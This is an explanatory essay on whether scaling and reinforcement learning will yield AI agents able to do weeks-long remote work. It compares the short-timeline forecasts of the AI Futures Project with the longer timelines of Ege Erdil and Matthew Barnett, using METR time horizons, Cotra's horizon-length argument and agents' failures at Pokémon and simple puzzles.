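# Whether scaling and reinforcement learning will yield AI agents that can do remote work over days and weeks

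## What is in dispute, and how the models are trained

Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps over days or weeks, noticing and repairing mistakes. Most remote work, meaning work a person could do entirely through a networked computer, depends on it. AI systems already answer hard questions and write good code, but forecasters disagree about how soon, and by what methods, these systems will be able to do a remote job. One camp expects long-horizon agency to come from more of the training AI companies already do. The other thinks it lags far behind reasoning and may need methods nobody has found yet.

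### A job that takes two weeks

Suppose a charity hires a remote analyst for two weeks to "fix the monthly donor report". Nobody has written down what is wrong with it. The finance director wants totals that match the accounts, the fundraising manager wants to see which campaigns worked, and the contractor who controls the database answers email every other day. On day four, the analyst still can't access half the records, so works on the charts instead. On day six, the director decides that people who gave once, years ago, no longer count as donors. On day eight, the analyst finds that refunded gifts were included in the totals on day two, so the figures the fundraising manager already has are wrong.

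Almost none of these steps is difficult on its own. Given a precise request, a language model could write each database query in seconds. Getting to that request is harder, because it requires asking the director the right question early, remembering on day nine what she decided on day six, finding something useful to do while the contractor is silent, and tracing an old mistake through everything that depends on it. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) listed similar demands for jobs in general: taking on long tasks with no clear criteria for success, coordinating with other people, and changing priorities when something gets in the way.

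Tests of AI mostly leave this out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that cover paid digital work. They found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, and concluded that high scores would not mean AI could do whole professions.

Remembering the director's decision takes coherence, which means keeping track of the goal, the facts and one's own past actions over a long task. Coherence is only one part of long-horizon agency, and a coherent model can still act foolishly. In a 2025 podcast for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett distinguished the two problems. Barnett complained that models lost the broad outline of a conversation within a few hours, which is a failure of coherence. Erdil answered with a short puzzle that models failed for reasons other than forgetting.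 One of ten files holds a password worth three dollars, and opening a file costs one dollar. Finding the password takes about five openings on average, so the sensible choice is not to play, but the models usually started opening files and lost money.

Coherence, at least, has improved since. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" and had worked since, partly because they stayed coherent through long tasks.

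### Two meanings of "long"

A task can be called long because it would take a skilled person many hours or because an agent runs on it for many hours. These times can differ widely. An agent might take twenty minutes to write a program that would take a programmer two days, and another might spend a whole night retrying a web form that a person would fill in within a few minutes. Garg (2026), in *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, asked whether a "sixteen-hour task horizon" refers to how long the agent runs, how much work it completes or how hard the work is. The measure that forecasters use most, the 50% time horizon, is based on the person's hours. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes with 50% probability.

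Human hours are still only a rough guide to a job. The analyst's two weeks come to about eighty paid hours, but a faster worker could not finish in one afternoon, because the director changes her mind on day six. Large projects are also easier to divide among several people than small tasks are. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of debugging one failing test, a one-hour task that several people could hardly share because each step depends on exactly where the last one left the code. The essay raises the possibility that the idea of a time horizon starts to break down once a project takes several weeks of full-time work.

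The kind of work matters as much as its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks, provided that the results could be checked easily and with few resources. The same post put the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. Together, these forecasts suggest that a horizon of decades on easily checked software tasks would not carry over to everything that researchers do in a week.

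### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. The program does this by reducing the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct fragment. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal about how proofs and programs work, because all of these help with prediction.

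The model learns less about how to carry a job through to the end. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued that the internet held enough text to solve language processing but not enough to produce reliable agents. They compared this to training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on only the text available in 1980.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For example, the model might be given software with a bug and a set of automatic tests that fail because of it. If the model tries sixteen repairs and three pass the tests, the program makes the steps in those three more probable and the steps in the others less so. No human needs to read the attempts. But if all sixteen fail, the program has no successful attempt to reinforce. Erdil and colleagues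 therefore expected developers to train a model first on records of professionals at work, so that it would sometimes succeed, and then use RL.

The method works most easily on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly. The standard example is code with tests. It is much harder to grade whether an agent has served a customer who never had a full specification in mind, or whether its code will be easy to maintain next year. The donor report is also hard to grade. According to *The Training Grounds* (leehanchung, 2026), the cheapest training tasks to collect are questions with a checkable answer that a model can settle in one turn, while the tasks that best teach long-horizon behaviour are expensive to build.

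Several companies now build simulated workplaces, or "environments", for training AI models. Mechanize sells AI developers environments in which a model has to add a feature or debug an application, and a grader scores the work to determine the reward. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes imitations of Slack, Gmail and other office software that developers can combine, so that a message asking for a change reaches the model halfway through its task. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investors put $16 million into another such firm, Plato, in October 2026.

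After all this training the model still only turns text into text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, often known as a harness, runs it in a loop:

1. The harness shows the model its goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account.
2. The model writes out a request to use one of them.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
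4. The model reads the longer text and writes its next request, and so on until it declares the work finished or the budget runs out.

The text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount that the model can take in at once. Two weeks of emails, query results and false starts will overflow it. Harnesses therefore have the model keep notes in files and reread them, or they replace the early part of the record with a summary. The weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, so on day nine it can use what it found out on day two only if that is still in the window or somebody, normally the model, wrote it down. Developers can also apply RL to the whole loop. *AgentGym-RL*, an open-source framework, trains agents over many turns of acting and observing, whereas simpler RL scores single answers.

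### Who disagrees

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that held up well enough for OpenAI to hire him a year later. He left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. His colleagues there include Eli Lifland, who ranked first in the forecasting initiative of RAND, an American research institute, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, continued scaling produces coding agents good enough to speed up AI research during 2027.

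The date in the title *AI 2027* is earlier than the team's median forecasts at publication. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication that median had moved to 2028, and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The group has kept revising its forecasts, and now forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again, and put actual progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

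Ege Erdil is on the other side, as is Matthew Barnett, though less clearly. Both formerly worked at Epoch AI. Epoch has no single view, although people often refer to "Epoch's view", and these two were at opposite ends of the range within it. When asked how long it would be before economic growth exceeded 5% a year for a couple of years running, Erdil gave a median of about 35 years and Barnett gave one of 10 to 15. Barnett thought his timelines might be the shortest in the organisation.

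In April 2025 Barnett, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, launched Mechanize. Fortune reported that the launch angered people who had thought Epoch was a neutral watchdog. According to Outsource Accelerator, a trade site, Barnett estimates that full automation will take 10 to 20 years, while Erdil and Besiroglu estimate 20 to 30. Mechanize sells material for RL, so its founders are hardly sceptical of RL itself. Neither camp doubts that machines will eventually do remote jobs.

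### The dialogue of November 2023

The argument took its present form in November 2023, when Habryka hosted *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation between Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each gave a median estimate of how many years it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

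Kokotajlo and Cotra differed partly over training. Cotra's earlier forecasts had given much weight to the idea that a task is harder to learn when it takes longer to find out whether one did it well. Someone balancing a broom finds out in under a second, while someone running a company may wait a year. Kokotajlo thought that short tasks could provide nearly all the training, with long ones as a "cherry on top". He suggested 100 trillion predictions of the next moment and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. A million seconds is eleven and a half days, about as long as the analyst's job, so even the long tasks would provide an enormous amount of practice. By 2023 Cotra largely agreed that short tasks plus tinkering were the default route, but she expected this to need more computing power and more drudgery than he did.

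They also pictured the resulting agents differently. Kokotajlo thought agents could still make errors, as long as they noticed and recovered from them often enough for a large group working in parallel to make progress. Cotra accepted this but doubted four years would be enough. She thought models were poor at learning something new from the material in front of them, and that developers would have to compensate, for instance by having agents reason aloud about what they had learned and store the lessons in an external memory. She pictured an AI engineer with instincts for coding, much as a grizzly bear has instincts for catching salmon, but without a person's knack for picking up an unfamiliar trade. Erdil thought the systems of the early 2030s would be valuable but still unable to replace an engineer. They "might lose coherence over long chains of thought", fail to debug complicated code,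 or have weak intuitions about which research to pursue.

Kokotajlo then sketched a fast scenario, and all three estimated how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be by 2027 if each stage of the scenario happened on time. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
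| 1. Early 2024: a bigger model reads screens, clicks and types | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: its developer trains it as a general assistant agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model and a better harness | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: it keeps learning from customers' tasks, and millions treat it as a co-worker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: it does almost all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

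The gap is widest at stage 4, where agents do ordinary computer work for millions of people and Erdil still thinks AGI by 2027 is unlikely. His estimate jumps at stage 5 because he read that stage as describing an AI that runs the laboratory by itself. He said that if the AI had automated only the research, his estimate might hardly have changed. Kokotajlo later stressed that the scenario was a thought experiment and that its events came about a year earlier than his median forecast. Some years later, in a comment under *AI Timelines*, he judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months later than in the scenario.

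The two men also looked for something to bet on. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, has ideas for machine-learning experiments that he would need engineers to build. He says he thought that AI assistants could probably do those engineers' work within 4 years, and that Erdil thought they probably could not within 15. Erdil has since cut his median estimate for remote jobs from 40 years to about 30. He did not cut it further because he judged that progress in reasoning had sped up but progress in coherence and agency had stayed on its old trend.

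### Five questions for the evidence

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a podcast essay, counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. That gap runs through most of what the two camps dispute:

1. Does the measured growth in the length of tasks that models complete tell us anything about jobs as untidy as the donor report?
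2. Is that growth exponential, with a constant doubling time, or superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before?
3. Do mistakes pile up until a long task fails, or do agents catch and repair them quickly enough to keep going?
4. Can RL teach tasks that last for weeks, when each attempt is slow and no program can reliably score the result?
5. How well do agents perform on the research, engineering, freelance and office work that people now do for pay?

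## The case that scaling and reinforcement learning will be enough

Models in early 2025 did well on tasks that took a person a few minutes and badly on tasks that took a day, and extra time on the long tasks hardly helped. Human programmers are far more consistent, since a good one can write both short and long programs and a poor one can write neither. AI Futures Project's blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon* attributes the difference to practice. Models had trained almost entirely on short tasks, and companies had only recently begun to give them longer ones. The post also argues that the skills behind long projects are general, so a model that has them should not need to learn each length of task separately.

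The contrast with people is less clear in the data than in daily life. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that its human testers had a time horizon of only about an hour. According to the post, people gave up because few will spend months on an invented task for modest pay.

### Why models learned short tasks first

The explanation goes back to Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did). The estimate depended heavily on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. She measured it in "subjective seconds". A subjective second is about as much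 experience as a person would process in a second.

A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback on each prediction immediately. If a company instead trained a model on two-week jobs like the charity's donor report and graded it only at the end, a single grade would cover hundreds of decisions. The decision to count refunded gifts, for example, comes on day two but does its damage on day eight. The grade would also depend partly on luck, such as whether the contractor writes back or whether anyone asks for a refund that month, so a careful attempt could score worse than a careless one. Training would therefore need a great many of these two-week attempts to distinguish good habits from luck. Cotra also listed as problems rare situations that matter a lot and easily measured proxies for success that reward the wrong behavior.

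Her formula for the total is:

training computation = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*^α)

*F* is the computation the model uses per subjective second. The part in brackets is the number of lessons the model needs, where *P* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *K* and α are constants. *H*, the effective horizon length, is the length of each lesson in subjective seconds. If a model learns something useful every second, *H* is 1. If it learns only from finished eighty-hour jobs, *H* is 288,000, and training a model of the same size takes 288,000 times as much computation. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and her median estimate of the computation needed ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations depending on the value she used.

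A long job can have a short effective horizon. Cotra's example was a customer service call. A company could train a model on internet text, then on transcripts of calls, and then use RL on ratings of how well it served customers. The call might last several minutes, but she guessed the effective horizon would be much shorter. Much of the training goes into writing sensible English, where feedback comes almost word by word, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Other abilities might take much more compute to train. Cotra thought a transformative model might need to match some human abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years.

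"Horizon" also has a narrower meaning in machine learning, which is how far ahead an algorithm takes rewards into account. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes this from Cotra's horizon, which multiplies the number of samples a model needs and depends on other things as well. So a two-week delay before a reward does not by itself determine how much practice the model needs.

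AI Futures Project used Cotra's idea to explain what models were bad at. It guessed that training was roughly 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Companies chose these tasks because they are cheap to run and easy to grade. A model can't practise founding a company a billion times a day. Even a billion video games, at ten hours each, would take ten billion hours.

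On this account, long tasks are expensive to learn from, but companies can reduce the expense. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If so, companies would be able to afford even a fairly long effective horizon sooner than her report implied.

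### What changed in 2024

The second step in the case is that nobody had scaled up training for agency very far. In his August 2026 interview with AXRP, Eli Lifland said this was Daniel Kokotajlo's view when the team began writing the scenario in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought that models already seemed very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, and that a few more tenfold increases in agency training might be enough.

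Lifland said that training has to teach a model several skills, perhaps most importantly to notice its mistakes and correct them reliably. The model also has to learn to break a problem into parts, tell whether it is making progress, and switch approaches when it isn't. A model can't look these skills up, and finished text shows little of them. A published program, for example, rarely includes the failed designs that came before it.

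Progress seemed to speed up once companies started. The time horizons METR measures had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the trend from 2024 looked faster. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, METR suggested that outcome-based RL, which rewards the final result, might be responsible. METR cautioned that the speed-up was hard to distinguish from noise and might have been a one-time gain from the easiest improvements. On balance, it still expected training for agency to make horizons grow faster than they had from 2019 to 2024.

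The timing fits the argument but doesn't prove it. The two models METR named as above the old trend, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also early examples of models that reason at length before answering. Better reasoning could have produced some of the gain, and Erdil's objection is that models' reasoning has advanced further than their agency.

Researchers have since trained agents specifically for long tasks. *KLong* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent for what it calls extremely long-horizon tasks. The team first trains the agent on recorded examples of long tasks, cut into pieces, so that it has the basic habits of an agent before RL begins. They then train it further with RL in a progressive schedule. An automated pipeline supplies the practice material by collecting research papers and writing a marking scheme for each task. This is the sort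 of work the short-timeline camp has in mind, in which long tasks are made in bulk and no person has to grade them.

### Skills that carry over

The third step in the case is that people don't need separate skills for each length of task, and models may not either. If models did, practice on ever longer tasks would not get them very far, because learning to do a year-long task would require a lot of year-long practice.

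The blog post gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who turned Facebook from a dorm-room website into a global company over twenty years. He had no single ability to carry out a twenty-year plan, but he could program, raise money, hire, learn new skills and work out which one he needed next. He worked on one stage at a time, with at most a vague idea of where it was leading, and regrouped when something failed. A person with these abilities treats a big project as a series of smaller ones.

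If that is right, early increases in task length are harder than later ones. The post argues that a model needs more new skills to go from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks, although both are increases of roughly a hundred thousand times. Lifland made a smaller comparison in the AXRP interview, saying that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate things, whereas a system that can already do a hundred-year task needs only slightly better agency to do a five-hundred-year one. He added that general skills such as better error correction help with many kinds of task and also at many points within a single long task. This is the team's main reason for expecting each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last.

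Lifland said he had trouble stating the argument in a formally sound way, and it relies heavily on a comparison with people. In *Timelines Forecast*, the quantitative supplement to *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) thought that for people the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks was smaller than the step from one day to two. They were unsure this would hold for AI, because models had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They also gave some weight to growth slowing down instead. A footnote suggests this could happen if each new horizon requires a large amount of training on tasks of that length.

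### How *AI 2027* trains its agents

The scenario *AI 2027* describes how early agents become remote workers. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, in the copy that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain does | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Trains Agent-1 in environments for coding and web browsing | Engineering |
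| January 2027 | Trains Agent-2 on recordings of people doing long tasks, and almost continuously with RL | Engineering |
| March 2027 | Gives Agent-3 a richer memory and a better way to learn from its own slow, careful work | Research breakthroughs |
| After March 2027 | Trains Agent-3 in new environments for research judgement and large-scale teamwork | Engineering |
| September 2027 | Builds Agent-4, which learns much more efficiently | Research breakthrough |

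Agent-1 knows more facts than any person and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it is bad at even simple long-horizon tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before. The scenario compares it to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". It is still useful because a manager can usually divide a day's work into smaller pieces.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 partly on recordings of people doing long tasks, which the internet lacks. It spends billions of dollars on these recordings, and a footnote estimates $4 billion a year for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. The company also runs RL on a growing collection of games, coding challenges and research tasks, and updates the weights every day with data that the previous day's version produced. These are all larger versions of methods that existed when the scenario was written.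 Daily updates would also let the model retain lessons beyond its context window. But updating a model that everyone shares is very different from one analyst learning one charity's habits by day nine.

The March 2027 steps are different, and AI 2027 calls them breakthroughs. One is a memory that doesn't depend on text. When a model reasons in words, each word fragment it writes carries about 17 bits of information, because it is one choice from a vocabulary of around 100,000. Each step of the calculation inside the model involves thousands of numbers, and passing those straight back into the model could carry over a thousand times more information. AI 2027 compares existing models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to write everything down. Its view was that no leading company used the technique in its best models, probably because it slows training for little gain. It forecast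 that research would fix this by April 2027, but allowed that some other method might do the same job.

The other breakthrough is called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets a model spend far more effort than usual on a task, by thinking longer or running many copies, and keeps the best results. It then trains a new model to reach those results quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned this way, with a search through possible moves providing the extra effort. The method works best where a program can check the answer. In the scenario, models are good enough at judging quality by 2027 that OpenBrain can also use the method for more subjective work. The donor report is subjective work, so applying the method to it depends heavily on this claim.

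Because coding is automated, OpenBrain can produce training environments quickly. Some give a thousand copies of Agent-3 a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a research problem to solve together. Judgement about what to research remains hard to train, because feedback is slow and data is scarce. In July 2027 the company releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee and very useful for remote jobs.

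The remote worker therefore arrives four months after the breakthroughs. In *AI 2027*'s forecast, it comes from new methods as well as more pretraining and RL. The additional training produces Agent-2, and thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help to find the missing methods. The sceptics, who claim that agency may need something new, could accept much of this story. To reject the forecast, they would have to dispute how quickly a nearly capable AI researcher could find it.

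### The argument and its weakest premise

The blog post, the scenario and Lifland's interview together support an argument with four premises:

1. Models fail at long tasks mainly because they have had little practice at planning, remembering and correcting their own mistakes.
2. These skills are largely the same whether a job lasts a day or a month.
3. A model can learn them mostly from tasks that are short enough to repeat many times and clear enough to grade.
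4. AI companies can greatly expand this training within a few years, and AI will help to find any method that is still missing.

If this is right, then within years rather than decades AI agents will be able to do remote jobs that last weeks, without a separate solution for each length or kind of work.

The third premise is the most open to doubt. It is Kokotajlo's old view that long tasks need only be the "cherry on top" of training, and it requires two kinds of transfer, from short tasks to long ones and from checkable tasks to vague ones. The argument that skills carry over supports the first kind much more than the second. For example, an agent could be excellent at planning a month of programming that is checked by tests and still fail to discover that the finance director and the fundraising manager want different reports.

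Lifland and Jurkovic treated this as a separate gap. They estimated how long it would take, at the 2024 rate of progress, to go from an AI that could complete month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests to one that could work from a vague description without tests. Lifland's median was 6 months, with an 80% interval from under a month to almost four years. Jurkovic's median was 3 months. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median of about 18 months.

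Lifland reasoned that a long project with tests already contains many vague stretches, so a model that can complete one has probably practised most of what it needs. But he and others had repeatedly seen models improve on easily graded tasks with less effect on real work than they expected. He thought models might be doing well on checkable tasks by trying many things and keeping what worked. FutureSearch's forecasters pointed to evidence of this in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which agents and people can check their score as they go. Human experts checked about 3 times an hour, while the agents checked 25 or 37 times an hour, depending on the setup.

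The fourth premise has a weakness too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland noted that the group's model assumes training data improves in step with algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen his forecast a little, at least where developers can't rely fully on AI-generated data.

### What the authors themselves doubt

The blog post recommends watching Claude, Anthropic's model, play Pokémon. At the time, Claude spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes. It often seemed to forget where it was, repeated things it had already done and got stuck in loops. The post says this seemed different in kind from a person having a short attention span, as if the model was "fundamentally confused about how to be an agent". The cause could be a lack of practice or something missing from the way models learn or remember, and we can't tell which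 from watching the game.

*AI 2027* also recognises that a shortage of long tasks cannot be the only obstacle, since a determined company could have a model write more term papers and finish more video games than any person ever has. People would still have two advantages. Evolution prepared them over hundreds of millions of years of seeking mates and avoiding predators, and they learn from far fewer examples than neural networks need. The paper's answer, in effect, is that companies can make up the difference by spending more. In its scenario, a cheap remote worker goes on sale two months before the breakthrough in learning efficiency, and even after that breakthrough Agent-4 uses computation about 4,000 times less efficiently than a human brain. This answer is most convincing for skills that a company can practise in bulk, and weaker for a job where the analyst has one director, one contractor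 and two weeks to learn how they work.

They are most uncertain about how long a time horizon would be enough. Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated the horizon an AI would need, at 80% reliability, to count as a superhuman coder. Such an AI could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but far faster and more cheaply. For tasks like METR's, Lifland's median was 10 years, and his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's interval ran from 16 hours to two working years.

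Lifland's figure of 1,200 years reflects his doubts about how well test results convert into real ability. For real work, timed against the best people with strong incentives, his median was 6 months, with an interval from one week to 12 years. METR's tasks give better feedback than most jobs do, and the people who set its times often knew little about the code. On some problems in METR's own software, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff. A model could therefore reach a long horizon when measured against newcomers and still be slower than a colleague who knows the project.

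New evidence has changed these estimates, but they remain uncertain. AI Futures Project reported that early in 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Later that year, the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to that milestone. It now gives most weight instead to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

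Someone can accept this mechanism and still expect a date after the 2020s. When Lifland recorded his AXRP interview, his median for the Automated Coder was around 2032. He gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and about a 25% chance of arriving around 2040 or later. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same past data and get an equally legitimate date in the 2040s. Lifland replied that this was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend they could agree on how to extend.

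## The case that agency lags far behind reasoning

Ege Erdil thinks that no available trend points to automated remote work within a few years. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, pointed out that no benchmark measures how close AI is to doing remote jobs. In his view, people with very short timelines are extrapolating from their sense of how impressive the models are, and nobody knows how impressive a model must be before it can do a job. His impression was that agency, which for him includes carrying out a plan and adapting it when circumstances change, had improved far more slowly than skill at mathematics or programming.

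He gave three estimates that spring. The first was the 30-year median for remote jobs in Erdil and Barnett's podcast, released in March 2025. In mid-April he told Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has invested in Mechanize, that a remote worker able to do "literally everything" would arrive around 2045. The essay, published on 26 April, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a roughly 30% chance of it happening within 10. The three milestones are nearly the same, so the ten-year drop between March and April suggests that the evidence only loosely constrains his estimates.

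### Why easy skills may be hard to build

Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills which come easily to people are often the hardest for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this to the age of the skills, since natural selection has had longer to refine older ones. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argued that age can't be the whole explanation, because basic communication is ancient, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. He added a second condition, that being better at the skill must have helped an animal leave descendants. Communicating better gives an animal little advantage if the rest of its species communicates badly.

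Nobody can directly measure how strongly natural selection has optimised a skill, so Erdil looks at how much people differ in it. We don't expect genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. Small differences suggest that evolution has already optimised the skill, which should make it hard for machines to match. People tend to assume the opposite because they judge a skill's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else.

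In Erdil and Barnett's podcast, Erdil used chess as an example. Players' Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results, are about 1200 for a medium club player and 2800 for a world champion. Under Elo's formula, the club player would be expected to score roughly one point in ten thousand games against the champion. Erdil estimated that chess programs needed about a 100,000-fold gain, from more computing power and better software combined, to cross that gap. But the champion's brain is about the same size as the club player's and uses about as much energy. If similar brains can differ that much at chess, Erdil reasons, evolution can't have optimised people for it, so human performance is a low standard for a machine to reach. People differ far less in how much food they need. Barnett thought they also differ far less in how well they assemble IKEA furniture, which most people can do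 and few do exceptionally well.

Erdil groups agency with physical skills as something that is hard for AI. This goes beyond his 2024 essay, which applied Moravec's paradox mainly to perception and movement, and Patel challenged it. Patel argued that animals can't book a flight or do a remote job, so long-term planning looks like one of the newest human skills, and by Erdil's own theory AI should learn it quickly. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that AI systems with the competences of animals might already amount to AGI. He thinks humans pulled ahead largely because language and imitation let them learn from much better material than an animal gets from its own experience.

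Patel suggested that evolution had built hunting skills into the lion. Erdil said the genome was too small to hold them. He estimated in a 2024 essay that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take around 100 terabytes to record, while the genome holds a few hundred megabytes. Evolution therefore can't have stored the skills themselves and could only have produced a brain that learns them very efficiently.

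This makes it plausible that people inherit an old, general talent for pursuing goals. It doesn't establish that a two-week project depends mainly on that talent, and Erdil's own test suggests that some long projects don't. He wrote in 2024 that senior managers differ massively in how well they lead companies, and he listed parts of senior management, along with software engineering and the abstract side of research, among the work AI would take over relatively early. Yet leading a company requires about as much long-horizon agency as any job does. The test fits better with small acts of good sense that almost everyone can manage, such as realising one has gone through the wrong door. Erdil called human variation one signal among many.

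The argument is also hard to use for predicting when agents will succeed. If people differ little in a skill, a steadily improving machine will be worse than all of them for a long time and then quickly overtake nearly all of them. Slow progress up to 2025 would then be weak evidence that success was far away. Erdil expects a sudden acceleration in agency at some point, but he has no good way to tell when.

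### Knowing what to do and failing to do it

Erdil's favourite evidence was Claude's attempt at Pokémon Red in early 2025. The internet is full of guides to the game, and Claude could probably have given decent directions to a player stuck in the Mount Moon cave. But when Claude played the game itself, it was stuck there for two or three days (Erdil told Barnett 72 hours and Patel 48). He said that when models went through the wrong door in a game and came out somewhere unexpected, they often decided the game was broken. Patel suggested that Claude only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy.

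Barnett had noticed the same gap when he tried using Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, for routine tasks. It kept returning to the same content, or got stuck on a page because the button it needed wasn't labelled "next". He thought a language model could have identified the right button if he had asked.

The file puzzles are short, so poor memory can't explain failures on them, as it might in a video game that lasts for days. Erdil took them from Colin Fraser, who posts tests of what language models can't do. In one, a model has about ten dollars and a folder of numbered files, one of which contains a password. Each command costs a dollar, and the model must find the password and keep as much money as possible. It is also told that if a file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, and one command is enough to get it. If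 it were in file 7 of 16, for example, file 16 would be empty, so file 7 would have to be empty too. According to Erdil and Barnett's podcast, even reasoning models opened files at random until they happened to reach the last one.

Fraser also set the puzzle in which models lose money looking for a three-dollar password. Both puzzles fit in a paragraph, leaving almost nothing to forget, which is why Erdil treats agency as a different competence from coherence. An analyst with a perfect memory could still fail to ask the director the right question. Larger context windows and better notes might fix forgetting, and companies know how to work on both, but better notes won't help a model that searches at random. The distinction also matters for measurement, because a model could complete longer tasks by keeping better track of them and still choose badly when nobody has told it what to do.

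A video game and a couple of puzzles are weak evidence for a general deficit. Barnett complained that critics sometimes try many things and report the one that a model gets wrong. Erdil replied that the individual examples mattered less than the overall impression. A person who knew as much as the models did would be far more useful than they were, he argued, so something had to be missing. He thought people struggled to name it because job interviews test for skills in which people differ a lot.

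Erdil also expected companies to fix their models' failures on particular puzzles once critics pointed them out. He said that as models solved the old puzzles, people found new ones that were no harder for humans. He may be right, but his view is hard to test with puzzles because he expects people to keep finding new ones that models fail. His argument also describes the models of early 2025, and their successors have since faced better tests, including unfamiliar games, longer tasks and paid work.

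### A new method, found while computing power grows

Erdil does not expect larger versions of current models to close the gap, and said in Erdil and Barnett's podcast that agency won't come from "training GPT 6 or 7 or 8". He expects researchers to discover a new method as their computing power grows, and then to put far more resources into it, much as they had recently done with reasoning. Pretraining would remain one part of a long process. In his view, more computing power helps largely because it allows more experiments.

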